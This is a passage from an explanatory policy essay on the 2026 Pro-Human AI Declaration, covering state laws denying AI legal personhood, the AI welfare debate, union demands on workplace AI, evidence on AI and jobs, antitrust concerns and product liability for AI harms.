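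The main federal proposals were still bills in August 2026. Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced the CHATBOT Act in April to give parents more control over children's use of chatbots. An earlier bill, the GUARD Act, would bar companies from offering AI companions to minors. Some supporters of the declaration would prefer the ban. A member of the Young People's Alliance, which signed the declaration, compared AI companions to junk food in the Washington Examiner, writing that they fill an emotional need "without building character, empathy, or real connection".

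### No legal status for machines

The No AI Personhood principle has two separate requirements. The first is that legislatures and courts must not grant AI systems legal personhood.

Corporations are legal persons because this is useful to people. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested something similar for robots, the most sophisticated of which might become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". *Tool or Colleague?*, an essay on nonsite.org, recounts that hundreds of AI and robotics experts signed a letter against the idea.

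A machine has no money of its own. Kalantry (2025) argues in *Legal Personhood of Potential People* that if AI systems were legal persons, injured people might be able to sue only the AI, while its developers kept their assets out of reach. Supporters of personhood have proposed requiring insurance for each AI system. Kalantry replies that developers might provide too little, and that victims would do better to sue the company. Ehrett argues that personhood would also give AI companies more political power, because they could claim to speak for the interests of the machines they own.

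Ehrett also argues that if a machine qualifies as a person because it is intelligent, people may come to see personhood as a matter of degree and those with intellectual disabilities as having less of it. He connects this with abortion and euthanasia. Many progressive signers would reject that connection but could accept the point about disability.

Several states had denied AI legal personhood before FLI released the declaration. The table shows the main states' positions by the summer of 2026.

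| State | Status | What the law or bill does |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Law since 2022 | Denies personhood to AI, animals, objects and parts of the environment |
| North Dakota | Law since 2023 | Denies personhood to AI |
| Utah | Law since 2024 | Denies personhood to AI, and also to land, weather and plants |
| Tennessee | Law since April 2026 | Excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and machines from the meaning of "person" |
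| Oklahoma | Passed the House 94–2 in March 2026 | Denies personhood to AI |
| Ohio | In committee | Declares AI nonsentient and bars it from marrying, owning property or running a company |
| Missouri | Bill | Declares AI nonsentient and excludes it from the meaning of "person" |

Washington and South Carolina were considering bills too. Tennessee's bill became law in April, according to FastDemocracy, which tracks legislation, though *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), an essay by Tony Rost in The Regulatory Review, still listed it as pending in June. Oklahoma's bill seems to have stalled. By June, High Plains Public Radio's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) described a law on AI in schools as one of the state's few AI rules.

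Legislators had varied reasons, and some had little to do with AI. After voters in Everett, Washington, gave a river legal rights, a state representative introduced a bill against personhood for nonhuman things, including AI and the weather. The sponsors of Tennessee's law worried about robots as chief executives, chatbots on election ballots and deaths linked to AI companions, according to Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). Oklahoma's sponsor wanted to stop companies from blaming accidents on their AI, and Ohio's cited "imago dei", the belief that humans are made in the image of God.

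Kalantry, who corresponded with an Idaho legislator and interviewed one from Utah, concluded that both legislators treated human genes as the test of personhood. Both states also protect embryos on that basis. She points out that corporations have no genes, and that both states made an exception for them. She would also deny AI personhood for now, but for different reasons: today's systems have no interests of their own, and granting them personhood would harm people.

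The bills in Ohio and Missouri go further than the declaration, which makes no claim about what machines feel. The bills try to settle whether machines are conscious. A legislature cannot decide that, although it can decide who may own property. Ehrett, who mostly supports the Ohio bill, thinks its wording is also self-defeating, since nobody needs a law to clarify that "hammers and hatchets are not persons".

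Rost suggests that such laws should expire after ten years unless legislators renew them, or that legislators should have to review them if a scientific body finds that the evidence has changed. He cites a survey of 582 AI researchers in which the median estimate was a 25% to 30% chance that AI systems will have some kind of inner experience within a decade. The declaration's ban on personhood has no provision for expiry or review.

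### No machines that would deserve it

The second demand, that nobody should design AI systems "such that they deserve personhood", applies to developers. The best-known argument for a similar position comes from Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, who later signed the declaration. His *We must build AI for people; not to be a person* (2025) warns about "seemingly conscious AI", systems that show all the outward signs of consciousness without necessarily having any. He thought companies could use existing techniques to build one within two or three years, combining fluent, emotional conversation with long memory, claims of subjective experience and apparent goals of its own.

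Suleyman saw no evidence that current systems were conscious. He worried that many users would believe they were, become attached or deluded, and begin campaigning for AI rights, which would divert concern from people and animals. Because AI that seems conscious would not come about by accident, he wanted companies to agree not to build it and to design AI that keeps reminding users what it is. He also called the study of AI welfare, which asks whether AI systems can be harmed or have interests that matter morally, premature and dangerous.

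His proposal is about how machines seem, while the declaration's demand is about what they are. A company could make a cheerful companion that seems conscious but deserves no moral consideration, or a dull industrial system that has experiences nobody notices. The No Deceptive Identity principle, which says AI should not claim experiences it lacks, deals with the first case, and the personhood principle deals with the second.

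Philosophers who study AI welfare object that Suleyman's approach could hide the second kind of system. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued that there is a realistic possibility of conscious AI in the near future, and that companies should start assessing their systems for it. They were concerned both about caring for machines that feel nothing and about neglecting machines that feel something. If a company trains a model to deny any inner life, the model's denials are no longer evidence either way. Suleyman could reply that a model's claims to have feelings are no better as evidence, since models learn them from human writing. That is true, but it is a reason to look for other evidence, such as how the system works internally, which would require the research he calls premature.

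Staff at Eleos AI, a research group that Long leads, also answered that people can worry about both deluded users and AI welfare. Suleyman worries that the research itself encourages the delusion, because users hear that experts take the idea of conscious machines seriously. This may well happen, though users were forming attachments to chatbots long before most of them had heard of AI welfare.

Some of the philosophers accept part of his case. Eric Schwitzgebel and Sebo, in *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy* (2025), argued that developers should design AI to provoke emotional reactions that fit its moral status. Their policy would rule out an AI companion that feels nothing but seems to suffer when a user leaves, as well as a machine that could suffer but looks like an ordinary appliance.

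The Catholic philosopher Alexander Pruss (2026) argues in *We should not make human-like AI* that it would be wrong to make an AI that behaves like a human, whether or not it is a person. His argument therefore avoids the question of consciousness. If the AI isn't a person, it draws out feelings that are fitting only toward persons, including a recognition of dignity. Novels and dolls may do this too, but readers know that a character in a novel cannot answer them, whereas an AI companion replies at any hour and remembers what they told it.

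To obey the declaration's second demand, companies would have to find out which designs might deserve personhood. No accepted test exists, so they would need to do welfare research or avoid building anything close to human-like. A signer who believes that personhood comes from God alone may see no need for this half of the principle, since no engineer could build a machine that deserved it. For signers who think a computer might become conscious, this half is the more important one, because the ban on legal status could wrong a conscious machine.

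## The case from organized labor: a say for workers in how AI is used

Some employers already use AI to watch, score and even dismiss their staff, and most American workers have no union to object on their behalf. The labor organizations that signed the declaration want laws against the worst of these uses. They also want the right to negotiate before an employer brings AI in, a right the declaration's 33 principles do not include.

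### Which unions signed

Hardin names three labor organizations among the declaration's supporters: the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the teachers' union AFT and the performers' union SAG-AFTRA. The AFL-CIO itself, the main US union federation, did not sign. Nguyen's article in The Verge called it a signatory, based on information from FLI, until FLI sent a correction. The article still lists a "Screen Writers Guild", probably a mistake for the Screen Actors Guild, the older of the two unions that merged to form SAG-AFTRA.

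The AFL-CIO Technology Institute is easy to confuse with the AFL-CIO itself. The federation's president, Liz Shuler, created the institute in 2021 on the recommendation of an AFL-CIO commission on the future of work. The Verge's correction calls it "a separate entity", and it is legally its own charity, but Cause IQ's *AFL-CIO Technology Institute* lists it as a subordinate organization of the federation. The institute had five employees and revenue of about $3.6 million in 2023. Its signature does not bind any of the AFL-CIO's 63 member unions, which have nearly 15 million workers.

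The federation's reason for not signing is unclear. It and the institute both signed a letter to Congress that spring (Economic Policy Institute, *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers*, 2026), so it does not avoid joint statements. One plausible reason is that its members disagree about AI. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?*, reports that spending on data center construction reached a record $6.5 billion in July 2026 and accounted for all of that month's growth in nonresidential construction. Electricians, plumbers and carpenters build these centers, and their unions have fought proposals to halt the work. Tyler Turner, the president of an office workers' union, replied that labor should unite against data centers because of the technology they make possible.

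### The supplemental statement

On launch day the institute published a supplemental statement, which appears below the principles on the page of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. In it, the institute supports "the spirit" of the principles and affirms the need for each of the five themes, but does not comment on the individual principles or mention superintelligence.

The institute adds its own starting point, that "work is an essential element of human dignity". The religious signers base dignity on what a person is, whether or not they have a job. If work is part of dignity too, even a generous payment to people who lose their jobs to AI would not fully make up for the loss.

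The institute also says that "we do not concede to the notion that AI adoption is inevitable". It wants workers to help decide when and how employers adopt AI, and argues that AI cannot replace the knowledge, experience and hands-on work that many jobs require. FLI's preamble, by contrast, warns that AI will replace people in most jobs. People who fear that AI will do the work well may want different limits from people who fear that employers will adopt AI that does it badly.

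### The eight demands in practice

The statement ends with eight demands, which repeat word for word the headings of the AFL-CIO's *AI in the Workplace*, a set of principles the federation issued in October 2025, three months before the New Orleans meeting. The explanations under those headings are therefore the best guide to what the institute meant.

The federation puts labor rights and collective bargaining first, with a union negotiating one contract for everyone it represents. It wants employers to negotiate before they introduce new technology and to provide notice, income support and retraining if jobs disappear. *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, a November 2026 Economic Policy Institute brief written for a series with the Tech Institute, reports that unions have already used contracts to limit surveillance and protect jobs. It urges lawmakers to strengthen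 bargaining through bills such as the PRO Act, which would penalize employers who retaliate and make it easier to form a union. Only about one American worker in ten belongs to a union, so a right to bargain over AI would do little for most workers unless organizing became easier.

The demand for guardrails concerns harmful uses of AI at work, such as systems that punish people for not smiling enough or for taking a bathroom break. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) describes Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls for a large health care company. Her hoarse voice caused her trouble with software that scored her empathy.

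California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, is the clearest example of such a guardrail. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026. It bars employers from relying solely on AI to discipline or fire anyone. If an employer relies mainly on AI, a person must corroborate the decision with other information, such as a manager's evaluation or a personnel file. The worker must also receive a written notice that describes the data the system used and names a human contact (Bot Mutiny, *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings*, 2026). SB 947 doesn't cover decisions on scheduling, pay or hiring, for which the AFL-CIO also wants human review and a right of appeal.

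On copyright, the federation wants companies to get explicit consent from creative workers, and pay them, before training AI on their work. SAG-AFTRA's 2025 contract for commercials forbids training AI on performers' data without their consent. But a contract binds only the companies that sign it and cannot stop other AI developers from copying a commercial off the internet, so unions also want stronger copyright law.

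The demand for training builds on work unions have long done well. The AFL-CIO describes unions' training centers as the largest training institution in the country after the Department of Defense. It wants AI training to use these centers and registered apprenticeships, in which people earn a wage while learning a trade. In March 2026 North America's Building Trades Unions, a coalition of 14 construction unions, announced a partnership with OpenAI to train construction workers. The partnership may produce many more electricians, but it does little to help bookkeepers who have lost their jobs to software.

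Labor also wants workers to take part in AI research and development, arguing that they know their jobs better than a distant engineer does. The AFL-CIO would require this wherever taxpayers fund the research. The best-known example so far is voluntary. New America's *How Labor Unions Are Navigating AI* recounts that Microsoft and the AFL-CIO announced a partnership on AI in December 2023. Unlike such a partnership, which a company can let lapse, a condition on public grants would apply to every recipient.

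On transparency and accountability, the federation asks for understandable explanations of automated decisions, penalties for companies whose systems cause harm, and a right for workers to override AI without retaliation. California enacted parts of this in September. AB 1979 keeps licensed professionals, rather than AI, in charge of clinical decisions. SB 951 requires employers to give workers more information about mass layoffs caused by AI. Fisher Phillips (2026), a law firm that advises employers, reported that the February version of SB 951 would also have required 90 days' notice, up from the usual 60. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), which sponsored the bill, does not mention a longer notice period in its summary of the final law.

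SB 951 depends on employers being honest about their reasons. A company that wants to impress investors may attribute ordinary cost-cutting to AI, and one that fears bad publicity may hide AI's role.

Government purchasing matters because public agencies are large customers. The AFL-CIO wants them to refuse unsafe AI and to negotiate with their employees' unions before adopting new systems. California's AB 2148 comes close to a purchasing rule. It requires public schools' employees and contractors to be people, so a district cannot avoid the requirement by buying automated teaching from a company.

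The final demand combines civil rights with the protection of democracy. The federation wants to bar systems that exclude people because of race, gender, age or disability, and to impose serious consequences for using deepfakes to undermine elections. AB 1883, another of the September laws, addresses a small part of this by forbidding employers to use AI surveillance to infer workers' emotions or collect data from their brains and nerves. Software that judges feelings from a face or voice can easily misread someone who has a disability or is hoarse.

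California's unions got these laws partly through political pressure. They backed nine AI bills and warned Newsom, a likely presidential candidate, that their support in 2028 would depend on his decisions. In June, the head of the Massachusetts AFL-CIO dismissed a Newsom order on AI as "just more research", according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026). By the end of September, Newsom had signed seven of the nine bills. The two he vetoed would have protected health care workers.

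### Why the main text leaves so much out

The 33 principles have no counterpart to five of the eight demands: those on bargaining, copyright, training, government purchasing and a role for workers in research. The demands and principles overlap most on transparency, which the Failure Transparency principle covers.

The principles cover some workplace problems only by chance. Psychological Privacy protects the "users" of AI, but an employee whose boss monitors her with AI is not its user. The Liberty principle might protect her better, because it forbids AI to curtail freedom of association. The AFL-CIO warns of surveillance systems that alert managers when somebody says "union", and such a system would arguably violate that principle.

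The omissions may have been a concession to win conservative support, but this is an inference that no public account of the drafting confirms. It is most convincing for collective bargaining, because Republicans in Congress have mostly voted against the PRO Act, and a principle on union rights would have required conservative signers to give up a position they had held for decades.

It works less well for the other four. Many conservatives like apprenticeships and want AI companies to pay authors, and signers such as Toscano and Bannon also worry about jobs. Ed Wytkind, then the institute's interim director, argued in *Major federation of unions calls for 'worker-centered AI' future* that protecting workers from AI united Republicans and Democrats as almost no other issue did. Another, more mundane explanation is that the federation already had a finished text, so the institute could attach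 its demands without negotiating each one with churches and parents' groups.

FLI does not seem to have objected to labor's agenda. By 7 May 2026 it had signed the letter asking Congress to put workers at the center of AI law. But the letter does not mention collective bargaining, so the signature does not show FLI's view of it.

### The teachers' guardrails

The AFT, a teachers' union, both fights AI companies and works with them. In a resolution, the union presents its *Commonsense Guardrails for Using Advanced Technology in Schools*, which educators helped draft, as a way to protect students' privacy and ensure equity. The union accepts that AI could personalize lessons and reduce paperwork, but worries that it could also spread bias and undermine teachers' judgment and job security.

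In May 2026 Weingarten proposed a stricter ten-point plan. It would ban screens up to second grade, when children are about seven, and ban AI that students use directly in elementary schools. It would also tax large technology companies to pay for independent research, according to Ground News' *AFT President Urges Bans on Screens, Student-Facing AI for Youngest Learners*. Delegates adopted the plan in July. The declaration's principles on children, by contrast, would not keep a well-designed chatbot out of a classroom.

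The union also accepts money from AI companies, which FLI had kept out of the New Orleans meeting. In 2025 Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI joined the union in creating a five-year, $23 million academy to train teachers in AI. Weingarten says the companies have "kept their promises" not to influence the curriculum, Education Week (2026) reported. The companies have been slower to accept the academy's safety and privacy standards, because they would have to change their products. The union was still negotiating over privacy in July, according to Education Week's *The American Federation of Teachers Has Outlined its Latest Priorities* (2026).

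The wider labor movement has also kept talking to business. Three weeks after FLI released the declaration, the AFL-CIO and its institute held a summit on AI and workers. Corporate representatives were among the speakers, according to *This Is How We Build A Future That Works For All* (National AFL-CIO News, 2026).

### The actors' contracts

Performers face an unusually direct form of replacement. A digital replica is a computer-generated copy of a particular person's face or voice, and a studio that owns one may not need to hire the actor again. Actors can demand that studios get their consent and pay them for a replica. Generative AI can also produce a synthetic performer, an invented character that doesn't copy anyone in particular, so no individual actor can refuse consent for it.

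Replicas were the easier problem to address in a contract. SAG-AFTRA won rules on consent and payment for them after its 2023 strike. Its 2025 commercials contract requires a performer's consent before anyone creates a replica. An advertiser also needs informed consent to generate a performance with the replica. It must pay one and a half times the session fee for that use, plus other fees, so a replica is unlikely to be a cheap substitute for a day's work.

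The union's 2026 agreement with the film and television studios goes further on synthetic performers. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* reports that the studios state they do not intend to use one in a human role unless it would bring "significant additional value". Members approved the four-year deal with 91.4% of the vote, according to Screen Daily.

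The strength of that protection is uncertain. RedShark News reports that the clause requires producers to *demonstrate* the additional value, but TheWrap describes a memorandum about what producers intend. The contract doesn't obviously rule out counting a lower budget as value. The union expects the clause, backed by arbitration, to confine synthetic performers to a few unusual cases. Whether it does will depend on how arbitrators, the private judges who settle contract disputes, rule on the first disputes.

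SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, told the AFL-CIO's convention in June 2026 that other workers face the same threat from AI that actors do. He argued that anyone whose voice a company can copy, or whose work it can use to train a replacement, has an interest in the actors' fight (SAG-AFTRA News, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA 'On The Threat Of AI In The Workplace'*). The comparison is fair, but actors have more bargaining power than most workers because audiences care which actor they see, while few customers care who processes an insurance claim.

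### What the evidence on jobs shows

Labor's demands are urgent if AI is already eliminating jobs. The evidence available by late 2026 points to trouble for young workers in some occupations but not to a general loss of jobs.

The best-known evidence of harm comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which used monthly records up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, fell by 16% relative to less exposed occupations, after adjusting for changes affecting whole firms. Employment of experienced workers in the same occupations held steady. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI automates tasks rather than helping people do them.

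*Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland paper, found that unemployment had risen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, especially among the young. People in those occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, but they were not leaving or losing jobs any faster than before.

Other economists found little or no effect on employment. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined a government household survey for June, July and August 2026. They found that recent graduates' unemployment had not jumped from earlier summers or risen significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. The result held when they also counted people who wanted a job but were not looking for one. In October the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research center,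 found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

These results can all be true, because the studies measured different things. If a graduate cannot find work as a programmer and takes a job in a café, the payroll study records a loss, while the survey records the graduate as employed. The survey also includes relatively few recent graduates, so it could miss a small increase. AI can create work as well as remove it, so a flat total can conceal large gains and losses. In *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026) separate the effect of higher productivity, which may lead a firm to hire more people overall, from changes in the tasks left for each kind of worker.

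None of this proves that AI caused the losses. Exposure measures reflect what AI could do in an occupation, which may be very different from what employers use it for. Technology firms also had other reasons to hire fewer beginners after their hiring boom during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the same pattern when they left technology firms out, which weakens that explanation but leaves others possible. In California, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 951* (2026) also conceded that policymakers "lack reliable data" on when and how AI contributes to layoffs.

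### Would labor's rules slow productivity and hiring?

Rob Atkinson, president of the think tank ITIF, thinks labor is trying to stop the process that makes countries richer. Technology eliminated the jobs of elevator operators and most gas station attendants, and society gained. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the AFL-CIO's efforts "will only lead to slower wage and economic growth", and that unions should instead push Congress for better programs for displaced workers.

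Employers have a narrower complaint about paperwork. Newsom shared it in 2025 when he vetoed an earlier No Robo Bosses bill that also covered hiring and promotion, objecting that it would have imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using even harmless tools, HR Dive reported. Many economists would add that any rule that makes dismissing people costlier also makes employers more cautious about hiring.

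In the AFL-CIO's announcement of its principles, Shuler answered the first objection by rejecting a "false choice" between American competitiveness and workers' rights. The federation argues that new technology usually fails when managers ignore the people who have to use it. New America cites three writers on business and labor who argue that companies earn the best returns when they combine new technology with training and workers' advice. If that is right, some of labor's demands would raise productivity. The argument is weaker as a defense of rules meant to keep a person in a job that a machine could do as well. Those rules have a real cost, and labor has to argue that they are worth it.

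Seth Harris, a labor official under Obama and later an adviser to Joe Biden, argues that it is reasonable to reduce the risks now even though nobody knows how large they are. The two sides agree on more than Atkinson's remark suggests. The first brief in the Tech Institute's series with the Economic Policy Institute was about strengthening unemployment insurance, much the same remedy Atkinson recommends.

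SB 947 probably costs employers little. They can still fire people for any lawful reason, but those that rely mainly on AI to decide must add a human check and send a letter. Kaymak's findings raise a harder problem for labor. If AI hurts workers mainly by making new jobs scarcer, dismissal rules and union contracts do little for people who can't get hired. SB 951 directs California's employment department to study AI's effect on hiring, but it does not require any employer to hire more people.

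## The case from progressive and consumer groups: monopoly power and company liability

Union contracts limit how employers use AI, but they rarely bind the companies that build it. The progressive and consumer groups that signed the declaration want to use competition law to limit those companies' power and liability law to make them pay for harm.

### What these signers argued before 2026

Few of them have said publicly why they signed. Alan Minsky of the Progressive Democrats of America, an exception, told Nguyen that Altman and Musk were flippant about the "continual economic maldistribution of wealth" and had contempt for the idea that "basic protection must come before profits". For most of the others, the best guide to their reasons is work that predates the declaration.

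Ralph Nader became famous for *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), in which he accused carmakers of blaming drivers for injuries that better design would have prevented. Congress passed a federal car safety law the next year. Public Citizen, which Nader founded in 1971, made a similar case about the dangers of humanlike AI design in its 2023 report *Chatbots Are Not People*. Public Citizen also counted more than 3,400 people lobbying on AI in Washington that year, over twice as many as in 2022. Common Cause has campaigned against the influence of money in politics since 1970, so the No Regulatory Capture principle is close to its founding purpose.

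Mike Kubzansky signed as an individual, but Omidyar Network, which he runs, published a roadmap for an antitrust case against Facebook in 2020. The government sued Facebook that December and lost in 2025, when a judge found that the company no longer had a monopoly.

Meredith Whittaker runs the foundation behind the encrypted messaging app Signal. In her 2021 essay *The Steep Cost of Capture*, she argued that the AI advances of the 2010s came less from new ideas than from data and computing power that a few large companies controlled. Researchers who needed those resources came to depend on the companies, which made independent criticism harder.

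### How control of AI concentrates

A company building an advanced model needs chips, data centers, training data and a way to reach customers. Nvidia designs most of the specialized chips, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out much of the world's cloud computing. Google and Microsoft can also add AI to search engines and office software that people already use, and those users' data may help improve the next model.

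These advantages can reinforce one another. In January 2025, Federal Trade Commission staff reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had invested billions of dollars, and the developers had agreed to spend much of it on their investors' cloud services. The staff warned that such deals could make it harder for developers to switch suppliers and could give cloud companies sensitive information about firms they also compete with.

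Whittaker, David Widder and Sarah Myers West argued in Nature in 2024 that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, solve little of the problem, because people still need expensive computing power to adapt a model and offer it to many users.

Even so, no single company has a monopoly on the best models, because several American and Chinese companies compete to build them. The worry about monopoly is better founded for chips and cloud computing, which all of those companies need.

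### What the power principles would require

In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids a company to gain or keep a monopoly by shutting out rivals, but lets it keep one that it won with a better product. The No AI Monopolies principle goes further, saying that harmful AI monopolies "must be avoided" however they arise. To carry it out, a government could block cloud companies from buying stakes in AI developers, make them serve rivals on equal terms, or pay for public computing.

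Some of this has already begun. The judge who ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally protected its search monopoly later barred it from making exclusive distribution deals for its search engine and its Gemini AI app. Two weeks after FLI released the declaration, the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn proposed public computing in a discussion draft called the Trump America AI Act. The draft would give researchers, students and small businesses access to computing power and data, some of it free, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

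The No Corporate Welfare principle has a closer counterpart in Congress. On 28 October 2026, the Democratic representatives Greg Casar and Maxine Waters unveiled a resolution opposing federal bailouts of AI companies and of lenders that fail because they invested in them. Luckey (2026) explains in *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies* that insolvent firms would have to go through ordinary bankruptcy and either reorganize their debts or sell their assets. Casar and Waters also want companies to disclose more about their AI debts.

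Promises not to bail anyone out are hard to keep in a crisis, because people can lose their savings when a bank fails. The resolution partly addresses this by proposing aid to households and protection for retirement funds. But it is nonbinding, so a future Congress could ignore it. Like the principle, it opposes bailouts but does not address the tax breaks that many states give data centers.

### Acemoglu on replacing workers or helping them

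Shared Prosperity is vaguer, but two of the declaration's signers have spent years studying how to achieve it. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize, argued with Simon Johnson in *Power and Progress* (2023) that new technology does not automatically raise wages. The effect depends on whether companies use it to do workers' tasks or to make workers more useful, for example by giving an electrician better information for diagnosing a fault or by creating tasks that nobody did before.

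The argument rests on simple arithmetic. Workers' total pay, W, equals the value of what the economy produces, Y, times the share of it that goes to labor, s:

W = s × Y

Replacing workers through automation raises output but lowers labor's share of it. Suppose automation makes an economy 2% more productive and cuts labor's share from 60% to 57%. Total pay then falls by about 3%. Output would have to grow by more than 5% for total pay to stay the same. Creating new tasks for people raises labor's share again.

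The worst kind of automation is therefore the mediocre kind, which Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo called "so-so" technology. Automated telephone menus, for example, replace staff but save companies little money and annoy customers. In 2024 Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. He multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI could profitably affect, about 4.6%, by average cost savings of about 14%. AI can now do far more than he assumed, so the estimate is out of date. Larger gains would help workers if their share of income held up, but if that share halved, output would have to double to keep their total pay the same.

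Acemoglu thinks policy pushes companies to replace workers. He and two colleagues calculated in 2020 that the United States taxed labor at more than 25% and equipment and software at about 5%, so a company could save on tax by replacing an employee with a machine that was no more productive. In a 2023 policy memo, Acemoglu, Johnson and David Autor, another MIT economist who signed the declaration, proposed bringing the two tax rates closer together and funding research on technology that complements workers.

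Autor is more hopeful about where AI could lead. In a 2024 essay, he argued that it could let people without elite training do more expert work, as nurse practitioners already do some of what only doctors once did. But he and Neil Thompson found that when automation removes the easy parts of a job, wages tend to rise while employment falls, because the remaining work takes more skill. When it removes the expert parts, wages tend to fall while employment rises. Legislators who wanted to reward "pro-worker" AI over AI that replaces workers would have to decide which of these outcomes counts as pro-worker.

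### Negligence and product liability

An injured person can usually sue a company in one of two ways. In a negligence case, she must show that the company owed her a duty of care, that it was careless, and that this caused her injury. Judge Learned Hand expressed carelessness as a formula in 1947. A company is negligent if it skips a precaution whose cost, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, times the size of the loss, L:

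B < P × L

Strict product liability concerns the product instead of the maker's conduct. If a bottle explodes because of a flaw in the glass, the manufacturer pays even if it was careful. For design defects, however, many states require the injured person to show that the maker could have used a reasonable alternative design, which is close to a negligence test.

The tests for negligence and design defects are both hard to apply to AI. A developer may not know how likely harm is, because it cannot foresee everything a general-purpose model will say. A plaintiff may need access to the model and expensive experts to show that a safer design was possible. Several companies also shape each answer, so each can blame another. For example, a model may be safe until a business customer gives it new instructions.

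Courts also have not settled whether a chatbot's advice is a product. In 1991, two people who had needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom guide lost their case against its publisher, because the court would not apply product liability to the ideas in a book. Other courts had held makers of faulty flight charts liable, since pilots use charts more like instruments than books. A chatbot resembles both a book and a chart. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* notes that courts are starting to treat AI systems as products, as the judge in the Garcia case did for complaints about design.

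Legislators could avoid many of these questions by making AI companies pay for certain harms no matter how careful they were, as American law does for blasting with explosives. Factkeepers' *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) argues that this would shift risk from society to the companies that expect to profit. The declaration does not specify whether liability should depend on carelessness. Its Developer Liability principle covers "defects", a term from product liability, and "inadequate safety controls", which sounds like negligence.

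### How one injury would fare

Suppose a telehealth company sells an AI diabetes coach that runs on another company's model. A woman with type 1 diabetes has a stomach bug, is not eating, and asks whether to skip her insulin. The coach answers yes, so she skips it and ends up in intensive care, because the body needs some insulin even without food.

Under existing law, her best claim is probably that the telehealth company was negligent. Suppose it could have sent every question about stopping insulin to a nurse for $300,000 a year. Without that precaution, one in 50,000 of the coach's million yearly conversations leads to an injury costing $40,000. The expected loss is 20 × $40,000, or $800,000 a year, which is more than the precaution would have cost, so skipping it was careless. The company might answer that its terms told her to check with a doctor.

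Her case against the model's developer is weaker. The developer could say that it built a general tool, that its contract forbade medical use, and that its customer wrote the instructions. A product liability claim would have to overcome the argument that words hurt her. If nobody kept a record of the conversation, she might not be able to prove what the coach told her, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently the next day.

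Most of the liability principles in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* would help her:

- Failure Transparency would give her a way to find out what went wrong, which in practice means that the companies would have to keep records.
- Developer Liability would let her pursue both companies over poor safety controls, though a court would still have to decide how good the controls should have been.
- AI Loyalty would hold the coach to a clinician's duty of care, so it would need to ask about her symptoms and refer her to a person.
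- No Liability Shield would stop either company from blaming the AI.

The last of these mostly confirms what judges already do. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger the chatbot had misinformed. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that Google had argued that users could check the answers themselves.

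In July FLI turned these principles into a model product liability bill (Future of Life Institute, 2026). The bill would treat the developer of an advanced model as its manufacturer unless someone else altered the model substantially and unforeseeably. The developer could not use contracts to shift its liability to business customers. Developers, distributors and deployers could be jointly and severally liable, which generally means a victim can collect everything from one company, which must then seek the others' shares from them. This would matter to the woman with diabetes if the telehealth company were bankrupt.

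### When executives could go to prison

The Personal Liability principle would not apply to her case, because one hospital stay is not a catastrophe and the coach was not aimed at children. Where it did apply, prosecutors would usually have to prove a guilty state of mind as well as a harmful act. American criminal law distinguishes between intending a harm, knowing it is practically certain, recklessly ignoring a serious risk, and failing to notice a risk a reasonable person would have seen. The principle does not specify which of these mental states is enough for liability.

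A rule that required intent would almost never apply, since few executives want a catastrophe. Rules that require knowledge have worked in other industries. In 2015 a judge sentenced the head of the Peanut Corporation of America to 28 years in prison for knowingly shipping food contaminated with salmonella, in an outbreak linked to nine deaths. An AI executive who released a system after seeing it fail a safety test would be in a similar position. But a rule based on knowledge also gives executives a reason not to run the test, so it would work best alongside the declaration's testing requirements.

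American food law has a stricter rule that avoids this problem. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a warehouse, even though he had delegated the cleaning. He had the authority to fix the infestation and had not done so. He was fined $250. Many lawyers would find it unfair to imprison people on the same basis.

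Causation is another obstacle. If a terrorist used a chatbot to help make a weapon, a court might decide that the terrorist's own crime broke the causal link between the company and the deaths. The Institute for Law & AI made a related point about civil suits when it warned senators that existing law does too little to make companies prevent criminal misuse.

The Future of Life Institute's press release, *Statement of Shared Principles on AI*, refers to "certain egregious AI harm", which suggests that the institute has only extreme cases in mind.

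### What loyalty would require

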